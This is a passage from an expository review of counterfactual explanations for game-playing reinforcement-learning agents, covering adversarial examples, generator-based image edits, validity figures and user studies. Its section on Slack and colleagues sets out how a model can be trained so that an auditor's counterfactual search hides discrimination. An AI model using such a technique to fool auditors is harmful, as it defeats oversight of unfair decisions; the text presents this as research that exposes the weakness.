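| The same sum, with changes to x₁ counted double | about +1.67 to x₂ | It would have come out if the second ghost had been further off. |

The sum is 5 short of the threshold. Each extra cell for the first ghost adds 4, so moving that ghost alone takes 5/4 = 1.25 cells. Moving the second ghost alone takes 5/3 ≈ 1.67 cells, which is the larger edit. If changes to x₁ count double, however, the 1.25 cells count as 2.5, and moving the second ghost becomes the smaller edit. Euclidean distance squares each change, so one large change adds more to the total than two moderate ones, and the smallest edit moves both ghosts.

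All three explanations are true of the same policy. But someone who hears only the third may well think the second ghost mattered most, although the policy gives more weight to the first. A reader who knows the distance measure can avoid this mistake, because the Euclidean edit is proportional to the policy's weights (0.8 to 0.6 is 4 to 3), and the two single-ghost edits together give the same ratio. However, edited game images are usually shown without the distance measure used to produce them.

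Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in their network that predicts law students' grades. They asked what would have given an average predicted result to a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With plain Euclidean distance, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. After they adjusted for the spread of each variable, it was 2.9 and 34.1. With summed absolute changes, also adjusted, her exam score had to be 34.9 and her grades could stay the same. The first answer is impossible on the usual four-point scale, but the other two are reasonable.

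The smallest edit to an image by Euclidean distance can be invisible. A policy might add up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and change its action if the total rises by 50. The smallest Euclidean edit then brightens every pixel by 0.005, about one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. If we measure distance by summing absolute changes instead, every way of brightening pixels by a total of 50 is the same distance from the original, including turning 50 black pixels white. A viewer could see that edit but would learn little from it.

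### When an attack and an explanation coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method return the same point. They assumed that the model's score is linear near the input, so that f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. To reach a target score s, the smallest Euclidean edit is then

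(s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² × w.

In the ghost example, the shortfall s − f(x) is 5 and ‖w‖² is 4² + 3² = 25, so the edit is 5/25 × (4, 3) = (0.8, 0.6). DeepFool takes the same step when the decision boundary is at a score of zero. A second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, moves the input in the same direction by an amount that depends on a constant. With the right constant, it reaches the same point.

With other settings, the points differ, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between them. The bounds get tighter as the input's score approaches the target score, so the methods agree most closely about borderline decisions.

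They also compared two methods, one for explanations and one for attacks, that try to keep the edited input realistic. Both search in the compressed space of a generative network, which turns each point of that space into a lifelike input. If the two methods share the same networks and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their results are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches move in the compressed space and L limits how quickly the generator's output can change. Keeping an edit realistic therefore doesn't by itself turn an attack into an explanation.

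In experiments on income, bail and credit data, all results fell within the bounds. For a neural network trained on the income data, Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The correlation between an explanation method's ranking and an attack's was at least 0.92 when both methods enforced realism or neither did, but only 0.63 to 0.74 when just one did. So the edits depended more on whether a method enforced realism than on whether it was designed to explain or to deceive.

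### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. The first is that attackers use a distance measure that favours tiny changes to many variables, whereas people more easily understand a change to a few. The second is that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they would not describe a close *possible* world, as an explanation should.

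Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Su and colleagues showed in 2019 that changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. That edit changes almost as few variables as possible, yet it explains nothing. As for possibility, other researchers had printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and found that they still fooled the network.

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changed features mean to people. "If your income had been £45,000" is informative because income is meaningful on its own, as age is, while the redness of one pixel is not. Lists of pixel values and lists of personal details are both vectors mathematically, so improving the search cannot supply the missing meaning. Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaningful features inside the network instead. An explanation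 might then say that the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They add that such clear units were the exception, and that one unit other researchers had examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

This account fits game-playing agents fairly well. The taxi agent's state has four named variables, so any edit to it can be described in a readable sentence. An edit to a game screen is readable only if the changed pixels together form a change we can name, such as a missing ghost.

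Freiesleben thinks that meaning can't be the whole difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. In one of his examples, a loan applicant claims to have two more pets than she really has, and the bank's system accepts her. This is an attack, even though everyone understands what a pet is. He argues that an adversarial example must be *misclassified*, meaning that the network's output differs from the true label, whereas a counterfactual need not be. If an image classifier were always right, the image closest to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9 would be a picture of a 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly.

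His second difference is that a counterfactual has to be the *closest* input with a different output, while an attack only needs a small enough change. A more distant counterfactual may include changes that don't affect the output. Suppose the closest counterfactual raises an applicant's salary, and a slightly more distant one raises it by the same amount and also changes her gender. The second makes gender look like a cause of the refusal even if the model doesn't use gender.

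Freiesleben's first criterion is hard to apply to agents. He defines only inputs with a true label as potentially adversarial, but an agent's input often has no single correct action. If two corridors are equally safe, neither "left" nor "right" is a mistake. We could instead call an edit adversarial when it makes the agent choose an action that leads to much less reward, but this requires knowing how good each action is.

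The criterion also concerns how the network relates to the world, which is separate from whether an edit explains the network's output. "You would have got the loan if you had owned two more pets" is a good explanation if the lending system does count pets, even though such a system is very bad. An edit can be an attack, an explanation or both, and it is still true of the policy when the policy makes a mistake in the edited state.

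### Does realism hide what the policy does?

Suppose Pac-Man turns away from a ghost, but would have gone right if the whole screen had been one grey level brighter. This counterfactual is true of the policy, but it is useless as a reason for someone who asks why Pac-Man turned away, because the two screens look identical to them.

A designer can avoid such pictures by requiring edited states to look like states from the game. The search then returns a readable image with the ghost removed. This image shows users that the ghost matters, but not that the policy also reacts to a change in brightness too faint to see. To that extent, requiring realism makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

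Freiesleben is sceptical that measuring distance by high-level features inside the network, such as properties of objects, instead of by pixels would solve the problem. One reason is that an adversarial image often looks almost identical to the original. Any sensible distance should therefore count the two as close, and the search would still find the adversarial one.

A defender of realism can reply that the game will never produce that change in brightness. On this view, behaviour in states that never occur is irrelevant to the decisions the agent will face, so an explanation should leave it out.

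This reply is right about ordinary play. Behavioural faithfulness is always relative to a range of inputs, and the states that the game produces are a sensible range. The reply is weaker if the range can change, for example because someone tampers with the screen or the designers release a new version of the game. Similarly, Browne and Swift accept that adversarial noise in images is unlikely to arise by chance, but warn that people may add it on purpose.

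The reply fails for the process claim. Suppose every ghost in the game casts a faint glow on the floor, and the network responds only to the glow. A realistic edit removes the ghost and its glow together, and the agent goes right. The viewer naturally concludes that the agent was reacting to the ghost's body. This mistake doesn't affect predictions within the game, because the ghost and the glow always appear together. But to find out which one the network responds to, someone has to show it a ghost without a glow or a glow without a ghost, and those edits are unrealistic because the game produces neither.

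Real networks may well be like this. Freiesleben reports a 2019 result by Ilyas and colleagues, who traced adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that predict the label very well but people don't use. If so, an invisible edit may be closer to what the network relies on than one that people find convincing.

Another, less interesting explanation is that the network is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Freiesleben, drawing on earlier work, points out that the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be one that the network never trained on. An invisible edit would then show how the network fails on such inputs and might have little to do with how it handles familiar ones. The flip alone doesn't show which explanation is correct in a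 given case.

### Retraining the network

Realism also has an effect when developers retrain a model. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on each of six datasets and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that training started from, and checked whether these gave the same output on the counterfactuals as the original. For another 100, they kept the random numbers the same and removed one training example.

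The table gives, for four of the datasets, the share of counterfactuals that failed on networks with new random numbers. The second column is for a method that searches the compressed space of a generative network, and the third is for a method that Black and colleagues designed for stability.

| Dataset | Smallest Euclidean edit | Edit kept close to real data | Stable search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 35% | 6% |
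| Seizures | 77% | 11% | 13% |
| Home-equity credit | 61% | 15% | 0% |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 20% | 4% |

Removing one training example was often nearly as disruptive. On the seizure data, 94% of the counterfactuals from one standard method failed after either kind of change.

A larger edit is less likely to fail in a linear model, because the model has a single boundary and the edit moves the input further into the region with the new output. In a deep network, moving away from one boundary may bring the input closer to another. Black and colleagues found that the size of an edit explained at most 17% of the variation in how often it failed, and about 5% or less on five of the six datasets. Their method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network's confidence is high and its output changes slowly. The resulting edits are larger. On the home-equity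 data, the average Euclidean size of an edit grew from 0.11 to 1.71.

A counterfactual that fails on a new model misleads a loan applicant, who may raise her income as advised and still be rejected. But an edit that changes the output of one particular network and few others is still true of that network, which is what matters to someone trying to understand it. The edit may even be more specific to that network than one that works on all 100, which probably reflects something in the data that every network learned. The realistic edits' better survival rate therefore shows that they capture what the networks have in common, not that they are more faithful to any one of them.

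The more recent *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to how a network's counterfactuals will behave. It studied classifiers with two parts. A large pretrained network, the encoder, turns an image or text into a list of numbers called a representation, and a small linear layer, the head, turns that list into a decision. Starting from each representation, the researchers searched within a fixed radius, and for a fixed number of steps, for another that would change the decision. On handwritten digits, two classifiers with different encoders differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, but the search succeeded 65 percentage points more often for one than for the other.

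Gemou and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the head from new random starting values. For one model that classifies film reviews, the retrained versions had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their success rates varied by 33 percentage points. For a model that combines film posters and plot summaries, success rates varied by 59 points and accuracy by two.

The original representation's distance to the decision boundary and its distance to the 20th-nearest real example of the target class both helped predict whether the search would succeed. The second distance matters because a representation can cross the boundary and end up far from any real example, which Gemou and colleagues call an unsupported flip.

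The same-function argument concerns networks that work differently inside but share all their counterfactuals. In the experiments with retrained heads, the networks differ only in the last layer, so they do nearly all of their computation identically, but their counterfactuals still differ. Whether two networks' counterfactuals are similar is therefore weak evidence of whether their decision processes are similar. However, Gemou and colleagues edited representations, not images or texts, and an edited representation may not correspond to any input that a person could recognise. They also used only linear heads, so networks trained as a whole may behave differently.

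A counterfactual for an agent applies only to the trained policy it was made for. Two Pac-Man agents from the same training program may reach similar scores but need quite different edits to the image before they move right. An edited image from one agent is therefore poor evidence about how the other decides, or how good Pac-Man agents decide in general.

### Training a model to mislead the search

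The edits discussed so far were all true of the network they came from, whatever their other faults. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that one part of a counterfactual explanation, the claim that the edit is the smallest, can be false.

"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" describes a hypothetical lender who wants to favour men without being caught. An auditor runs a standard counterfactual search on rejected applicants to compare how much men and women would have to change to get a loan. The lender trains the model so that these amounts look equal. But after a slight alteration to a man's application, such as changing his age by half a year, the same search finds a much smaller change that would get him the loan.

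The trick exploits the way most of these searches work. They start at the original input and repeatedly take a small step that improves the result. They stop when no small step improves it further, even if there is a better counterfactual nearby. Slack and colleagues trained the model so that a search from the original application ends at a distant counterfactual, while a search from the slightly altered one ends at a near counterfactual.

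One test used a dataset about violent crime in American communities. The auditor's search, using the method of Wachter and colleagues, gave an average distance to a favourable prediction of 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. After the small alteration, the distance for the second group fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, against 81.2% for an ordinary model. With three other search methods, the alteration reduced the distance by a smaller factor, between 2.3 and 4.5. The misleading counterfactuals were about as realistic as normal ones, so a check for realism would probably not have exposed them.

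Slack and colleagues measured all these distances from the unaltered input, so the near counterfactual was available from the start and the auditor's search missed it. The reported edit did change the prediction, as claimed, but it was about 20 times larger than necessary.

Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage to 1.2 times, but the model was only 75.3% accurate in that test. Starting from a completely random point left an advantage of 4.3 times. Searching over fewer features and using smaller models also reduced the advantage, although the smaller models were less accurate.

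A search for the closest edit can stop at a local minimum by accident, and the explanation then loses much of its value as evidence. Only the closest edit that changes the action guarantees that the policy takes the original action in every closer state. An edit that isn't the closest may also include changes that had no effect on the action. A program can check every closer state for the taxi agent but not for a game screen, so a user who sees an edited image usually has to trust that no smaller edit would have changed the action.

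## How edited game images are made and how often they change the action

A generative network produces the edited game screen, so the user has to trust that the edit changes the agent's action, as well as trusting the size of the edit. If the action stays the same, the explanation's claim is false and there is nothing to interpret. Saulières counts only five methods that explain agents with counterfactual states. Two of them generate Atari screens, and how they generate them affects what the images can show.

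### Taking the action out of a picture and putting it back

Olson and colleagues start with a trained agent and cut its network in two just before the end. Everything up to the last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before the output, forms a function A. It turns the screen s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s). A small function π then turns z into a probability for each action, so the agent as a whole computes π(A(s)). (Here π is only the last step of the policy.)

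They let the agent play for 25 million steps, with some random moves for variety, and recorded the screens and the action probabilities. On these recordings they trained three new networks:

- an encoder E, which compresses a screen into 16 numbers, E(s)
- a generator G, which redraws the screen from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities
- a discriminator D, which guesses the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone.

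Training pushes the redrawn screen to match the original pixel by pixel. Olson and colleagues found that with only this target, the generator doesn't use the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers already contain what it needs. They therefore train D to guess as well as it can, and train the encoder to make D's guesses as uncertain as possible. If this works, the 16 numbers describe the screen without revealing the action. The generator then has to fill in the missing parts from the probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes those parts of the screen.

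A weight λ sets how strongly training removes information about the action from the 16 numbers. A low λ makes the edits nearly invisible, and a high λ distorts the images. Olson and colleagues set λ to 50 for most agents, but used 100 for the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship, to make its edits easier to see. The size of an edit therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ, so a large edit doesn't mean that the agent's action is hard to change.

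### A search through the agent's last hidden layer

To draw a counterfactual state, the generator needs a new set of action probabilities. To get them, Olson and colleagues look for a hidden state, close to the agent's actual one, that leads to the desired action. Simply setting the desired action's probability to 100% would give the generator an input unlike those it was trained on, and the image would look wrong.

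Changing the hidden layer's values, z, without constraint could produce values that no screen would. So they train another pair of networks, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, in which one network (E_w) translates z into a smoother space of 128 numbers and the other (D_w) translates it back. When they ran the agent with its hidden layer translated there and back, its average score stayed the same, so the translation preserves what the agent needs to play.

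The search should then find the point z* that minimises

‖E_w(A(s)) − z*‖², subject to a′ being the most probable action under π(D_w(z*)).

In practice, they minimise a sum without the strict condition:

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)),

where π(·, a′) is the probability of the new action a′. The distance term keeps the point close to the original, and the logarithm falls as a′ becomes more probable. Raising the probability from 50% to 90%, for example, lowers the logarithm by about 1.6, so it pays off if the squared distance grows by less than 1.6. The sum doesn't tell the search to stop as soon as a′ becomes the most probable action, so the result may lie beyond the closest suitable point.

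The edited image is

s′ = G(E(s), π(D_w(z*))).

In this formula, the hidden layer affects the image only through the action probabilities, which for Space Invaders are six numbers. Two very different hidden states with the same probabilities would give the same image. So although the method needs access to the network's internals, its images carry no more information about them than those six numbers do. Olson and colleagues also tried giving the generator the point z* itself, but they saw no difference in quality and kept the simpler version.

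The formula also shows that the finished image need not change the action. The search requires the *hidden state* to favour a′. The generator then draws an image to match the new probabilities, but the method never runs the agent on that image. Huber and colleagues make the same criticism.

Olson and colleagues didn't score their images this way because an agent may give a′ a high probability on an obviously fake image, or on an adversarial one with invisible changes. A high score therefore wouldn't prove that an image is a good explanation, but low scores would still prove that many of the images are bad explanations.

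### Extra submarines and missing shots

Some of the edited images are easy to understand. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes. One edit recolours the cube to the upper right, as if the player had already visited it, and is meant to make the agent hop to the upper left instead. In the submarine game Seaquest, an edit adds an enemy on the left and is meant to make the submarine turn round and fire.

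Other images are clearly wrong. One Seaquest edit contains two submarines, although no training screen did. Saulières shows a Ms Pac-Man edit meant to make the agent go left, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from it.

Small objects are especially likely to go missing. A shot in Space Invaders covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the average error, while tiny errors across the background add up. Olson and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring any error of up to 2 levels on the 255-level colour scale, but shots still disappear occasionally. They warn that this could matter more in a game like Pong, where the ball is tiny but essential.

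They also report that for many choices of a′ the image doesn't change. A deterministic policy always takes the same action on the same screen, so in these cases the method has found no counterfactual state. For each screen in their user study, they picked the action that had moved the search furthest.

### Sorting screens by action

GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, treats the task as image translation. Translation networks can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. Huber and colleagues replace the horse and zebra groups with groups of recorded screens, sorted by the action the agent took, such as "left" or "right". To answer "why not right?", they use the network to translate the current screen into the "right" group.

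They use an existing design called StarGAN, which can translate between more than two groups. Its generator G takes a screen and a target action. Its discriminator has two jobs: to tell real screens from generated ones, and to guess which action the agent took on a screen. Training minimises

L_G = L_adv + L_cls + 10 L_rec.

- L_adv falls when the discriminator can't tell the edited screen from a real one.
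- L_cls = −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)) falls when the discriminator guesses that the agent would take a′ on the edited screen.
- L_rec = ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ falls when translating the edited screen back to the original action a restores the original screen.

The reconstruction term discourages needless changes because the generator must be able to undo its edits. But no term directly measures the distance between the original and edited screens, so the method only loosely approximates the smallest edit.

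The quality of the recordings affects how often the edits produce the intended action. Huber and colleagues collected 400,000 screens for each agent. For the Pac-Man agents, they dropped the random moves, removed duplicates and evened out the number of screens per action, which left one agent with only 40,580. When they skipped this cleaning for another agent, the share of edits that produced the intended action fell from 59% to 45%.

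The method needs no access to the agent's weights, so it works for any kind of agent. Training the generator requires only a record of the agent's actions from the agent, with no need to query it.

### Causes and companions of an action

This design may have a problem that Huber and colleagues did not measure. During training, the discriminator checks whether an edited screen fits the action "right", based on which screens went with which actions in recorded play. An edit may show what usually accompanies an action, whether or not it causes the action. Suppose an agent goes right only to escape ghosts on the left, but in its recorded games there were usually pills on the right when it did so. The discriminator can use the pills to predict "right", so the generator can succeed by drawing more pills.

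*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, gives some support for this worry. The researchers generated counterfactual X-rays for a network that detects pneumonia. They explain that ordinary image translation between healthy and sick lungs would not explain the network, because the network sometimes gives the wrong diagnosis and may not use every feature that distinguishes the two groups, for example if some features are redundant. They therefore added the network's own decision to the training loss. Sorting screens by the agent's actual actions removes the problem of wrong labels, but not the problem of redundant features.

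The method of Olson and colleagues has the same weakness, because their encoder must remove everything D could use to guess the action, including things the agent ignores. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a building, one of their edits moves the climber's legs from a sideways stance into one ready for climbing. The agent may respond to the legs, but the stance also results from the climber's previous moves. If upward moves tend to come in runs, the climbing stance would accompany "up" even if the agent ignored the legs.

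The generators don't redraw everything that might be correlated with an action. The evidence comes from the Space Invaders agent that can't see its own ship. The ship's position can't cause this agent's actions, but it might well be correlated with them, since earlier moves put the ship where it is. Olson and colleagues report that their edits never moved this agent's ship. Huber and colleagues show examples in which neither method moved it, even when the new action was the opposite of the original. For a normal agent, both methods sometimes changed the ship.

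The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because this agent's choice depends entirely on the rest of the screen. Once the discriminator can use the aliens, shots and barriers, the ship's position adds little information. The worry is greater for features that can stand in for what the policy uses, such as a ghost's body when the policy responds only to its glow.

Medical images provide a more extreme case. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Mertes and colleagues on 560 brain scans that a classifier had labelled as free of tumours. The edits changed the label for most scans. But the pixel-by-pixel distance between each edited scan and its original was greater than the distance between 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset. The edited scans were also unusually similar to one another, and Kelly and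 colleagues conclude that the generator had learned to turn every scan into much the same picture. Such a picture changes the label but explains very little about the particular patient's scan.

They also say that when one opaque network is used to explain another, it is hard to tell whether a feature of the image comes from the classifier's decision boundary, from what the generator learned about normal images, or from a quirk of the search.

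### How often the edits work

Huber and colleagues tested both methods on five agents by running each agent on its edited screens. *Validity* is the share of edits that produced the intended action. *Sparsity* is the share of pixel values left unchanged. In the table, CSE is their name for the method of Olson and colleagues.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, CSE | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, CSE |
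|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal rewards | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Huber and colleagues point out that the task is harder than a yes-or-no one because the agents choose between five actions in Pac-Man and six in Space Invaders. An agent that picked its action at random would hit the target 20% of the time in Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. GANterfactual-RL's results look better against these low baselines, but CSE did only about as well as chance for four of the five agents. For those four, an image from CSE is almost no evidence that the agent would take the action in its caption.

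GANterfactual-RL does far better than chance, but for two of the three Pac-Man agents, more than half of its images fail to make the agent choose the intended action. The images may change the action more often than these figures suggest, because an edit meant to produce "right" counts as a failure if it produces "up". Such an image would still be a counterfactual state in the looser sense, but its caption would name the wrong action.

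Huber and colleagues give two reasons for CSE's low scores. Its training accounts for actions only in the compressed spaces, with no constraint on the final pixels, and it focuses on producing descriptions that don't depend on the action. They think this focus is why CSE can still help expose an agent with a blind spot, because it leaves irrelevant objects alone even if its changes to the relevant ones fail to produce the right action.

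A third measure, *proximity*, is 1 minus the average change in pixel value, measured as a share of the full colour range. It lies between 0.992 and 0.998 for both methods and all agents. An edit can score this high even if it removes a ghost, because most of a game screen is background and the average barely changes.

Proximity and sparsity are more informative together. For the Pac-Man agent rewarded for survival, GANterfactual-RL has a proximity of 0.995 and a sparsity of 0.45, so 55% of the pixel values change, by an average of about 2.3 levels out of 255. A viewer notices that a ghost has gone, but the agent also receives thousands of faint changes. Since networks can react to changes that people can't see, even a valid edit of this kind doesn't prove that the missing ghost changed the action. These agents shrink the screen and remove its colour before processing it, which may smooth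 out some of these faint changes. A better check would be to copy only the visible change into the original screen and run the agent again.

### One edited frame, copied four times

The agents in both studies receive four frames at a time, the current one and the three before it, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving. Both generators produce only the current frame, so Huber and colleagues ran the agent on four copies of each edited frame.

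In the copied version, nothing moves. A ghost that was chasing Pac-Man now stands still, and so does a shot that was about to hit the ship. Either the edit or the loss of motion could therefore change the agent's action. If the agent turns right when a ghost is removed, it may be because that ghost is gone or because the others seem to have stopped. The loss of motion could also make a good edit fail, so the validity figures might be too low. But both methods were tested the same way, so the loss of motion is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them.

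A simple control is to copy the *unedited* frame four times and run the agent on that. If the action already changes, the edit isn't responsible. Replacing only the newest frame and keeping the three older ones would preserve some motion, but the agent's input would show a ghost in three frames and none in the fourth, which doesn't happen in normal play either. A consistent counterfactual would need edits to all four frames.

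The problem also affects what the generators learn. The recorded action may depend on a shot's direction, but a single frame can't show direction. The generator therefore has to change something else, such as the shot's position, to draw a screen that suits a different action. The resulting image makes the action seem to depend on that visible feature, even if the agent was responding to movement.

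### Asking the policy directly

Methods that run the policy on every candidate avoid most of these errors. Elashkin and Grumberg do this for small worlds in which a few variables describe each state. Their program, STACHE, starts at the query state and runs the policy on every state one step away, then moves outwards from the states where the action stayed the same. Because it visits states in order of distance, the first one it finds with a different action is a closest counterfactual state. Validity is 100% because the program has already run the policy on every counterfactual it returns.

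The search also maps the connected region of states around the query state in which the action stays the same. For a fully trained taxi agent about to pick up a passenger, this region has three states, which differ only in the destination. For the same agent driving south towards a passenger, it has 125 of the game's 500 states. A half-trained agent in that position wrongly drove north, and every one-step change altered its action. Such a map is good evidence for the dependence claim, at least locally, because it includes the edits that don't change the action.

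In a small grid world, Elashkin and Grumberg found a position where the agent moved forward but almost any change made it turn. They describe this as a lack of confidence, but it shows only that the action is sensitive to changes there. A policy could give "forward" a probability of 99% in that state and "turn" a probability of 99% in a neighboring one.

This kind of search is impossible for game screens. A grey frame of 80 × 80 pixels has up to 12,800 neighbours that differ by one grey level in one pixel, and about 82 million states at distance two. Elashkin and Grumberg's version that stops at the closest counterfactual still has to check every nearer state. They also note that the user's choice of variables determines which states count as close, and that some edited states can't occur in play. In the taxi game, 96 of the 500 states never occur.

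Kelly and colleagues show how to query an image classifier without checking every possibility. For a healthy brain scan, they find the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, and identify a small set of its pixels that is enough for that label. They then choose a patch of the healthy scan and shift its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set, running the classifier after each step. If the patch isn't enough, they try a larger one. This changed the label in 85% of cases with a fairly small visual change. They accept that the edited patch may not look like a real tumour, because they are studying the classifier, not the disease. Nobody seems to have tried this on game screens, but nothing in the procedure rules it out.

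Another method, RACCER, tries sequences of actions in a simulator until it reaches a state where the policy acts differently. It gives priority to states that take few steps to reach, that the policy itself would probably reach, and that chance events are unlikely to disrupt. Gajcin and colleagues compared three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in their bike-sharing study. One version, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and searches for a different path from there.

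All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested. This figure isn't comparable with the validity scores for Atari games, because here any different action counted. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so moving six bikes instead of five would be enough. The methods differed more in other respects:

| Method | Realistic states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
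|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 0.001 s |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 s |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 s |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training beforehand. Some of its edited states broke the stations' limits, whereas RACCER's states are always possible because the simulator produced them. But a few steps of play change many things at once, and even the best version altered almost a third of the 38 features. If the weather, the bike counts and the shortages all differ, the user can't tell which of them changed the agent's choice.

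In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) also use the course of play, but they don't run the policy on the screen they generate. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action. They train a second model on the same recordings in reverse. A user names the action she expected, the forward model predicts where it would have led, and the reverse model predicts what the world should have looked like beforehand. This gives a state from which the action *leads* to that outcome, but the policy might not choose the action there. In recordings of the agent's own play, the states that lead to an outcome through an action are usually states where the policy chose that action, so this is another case of learning what accompanies an action.

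### When actions are amounts

Many agents choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a short list. An agent that controls an insulin pump chooses a dose, and a tiny change in blood sugar may alter the dose from 0.5 to 0.5001 units. This change satisfies the condition π(s′) ≠ π(s) but explains nothing. The definition of a counterfactual state for such an agent has to specify how different the new action must be, and which states qualify depends on the threshold the user chooses.

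Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by changing the question. They keep the starting state and look for a different *sequence of actions* that would have earned more reward. Among such sequences, they want the one closest to what the agent did, where the distance is

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ),

so that each change counts in proportion to the original action. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. To find these sequences, they train a new policy that earns the usual reward minus a penalty for distance. In one example, slightly different insulin doses over an hour raise the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the new policy found a better sequence for 81% of the test cases, while rerunning the original policy found one for 61%.

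This can help a doctor improve a treatment plan. But it shows what the agent *should* have done, using a second policy that Dong and colleagues trained for the purpose. The method doesn't edit the original policy's input, so we learn almost nothing about what that policy's doses depend on. *TalkToAgent* (2025) takes a similar approach to control tasks. Users can ask about another action, a more cautious or aggressive style, or a different policy, and the system compares the states and rewards that would follow.

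### If every edit were valid

Many of the failures described here are errors of the generator or the test, and better engineering could remove them. They include missing shots, extra submarines, frozen ghosts and, most seriously, images that don't produce the intended action. A program can already screen out this last kind easily by running the policy on each image before showing it and discarding the image if the action is wrong. Every remaining image would then support the flip claim, provided that the agent received a proper set of four frames.

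Discarding the failed edits would bias the sample. For the Pac-Man agent rewarded for survival, it would remove 54% of the edits, and the rest would come disproportionately from situations where the patterns in recorded play match what the policy responds to. Someone who used them to judge what the agent generally depends on might overestimate the importance of features that the generator is good at changing.

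Valid edits can also contain changes that don't matter. For comparison, Olson and colleagues searched 25 million recorded frames for one in which the agent had taken a different action, picking the frame closest to the query state in the agent's hidden layer. The agent's policy chose that action in the frame, unless the move was random. For the agent that couldn't see its own ship, the ship was often in a different place in the two frames. A user who took every change as a reason would wrongly conclude that the agent responds to its ship's position. Undoing the changes one at a time, and in combination where two might have the same effect, would show that the ship's position doesn't affect the action.

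None of this supports the claim that counterfactual explanations reveal how an agent decides. Even STACHE's exact results for the taxi agent would stay the same if you replaced the network with a table listing its action for each of the 500 states.

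## What people learn from edited game images

Olson and colleagues argued that a good explanation helps people understand an action, so it can only be tested on people. They ran two studies with people who weren't experts in machine learning, and Huber and colleagues later ran a third. In two of the three studies, participants had to use the images to work out something the researchers had built into the agents. Correct answers in those studies are therefore some evidence that the images carry information about the agent.

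### How real the images look

In the first study, 30 people played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated how real 30 images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten were real frames, ten were generated edits, and ten came from a stripped-down generator that lacked most of the method's other networks. The average ratings were 4.97 for real frames, 4.00 for the edits and 1.93 for the stripped-down generator.

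Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the edits and the real frames (p = 0.458). But the gap is almost a full point, so this result doesn't show that people can't tell them apart. The study also provides no evidence about the agent, because participants judged only the pictures. A generator that drew convincing frames unrelated to the agent's policy would have scored just as well.

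### Finding the agent that can't see its ship

For the second study, Olson and colleagues needed a broken agent that people couldn't identify by watching it play. They tried hiding different parts of the game from agents. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the half it could see. When they hid the shots, it spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The researchers couldn't train an agent to play well with the aliens hidden. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. After 160 million steps of training, this agent scored about as well as a normal one.

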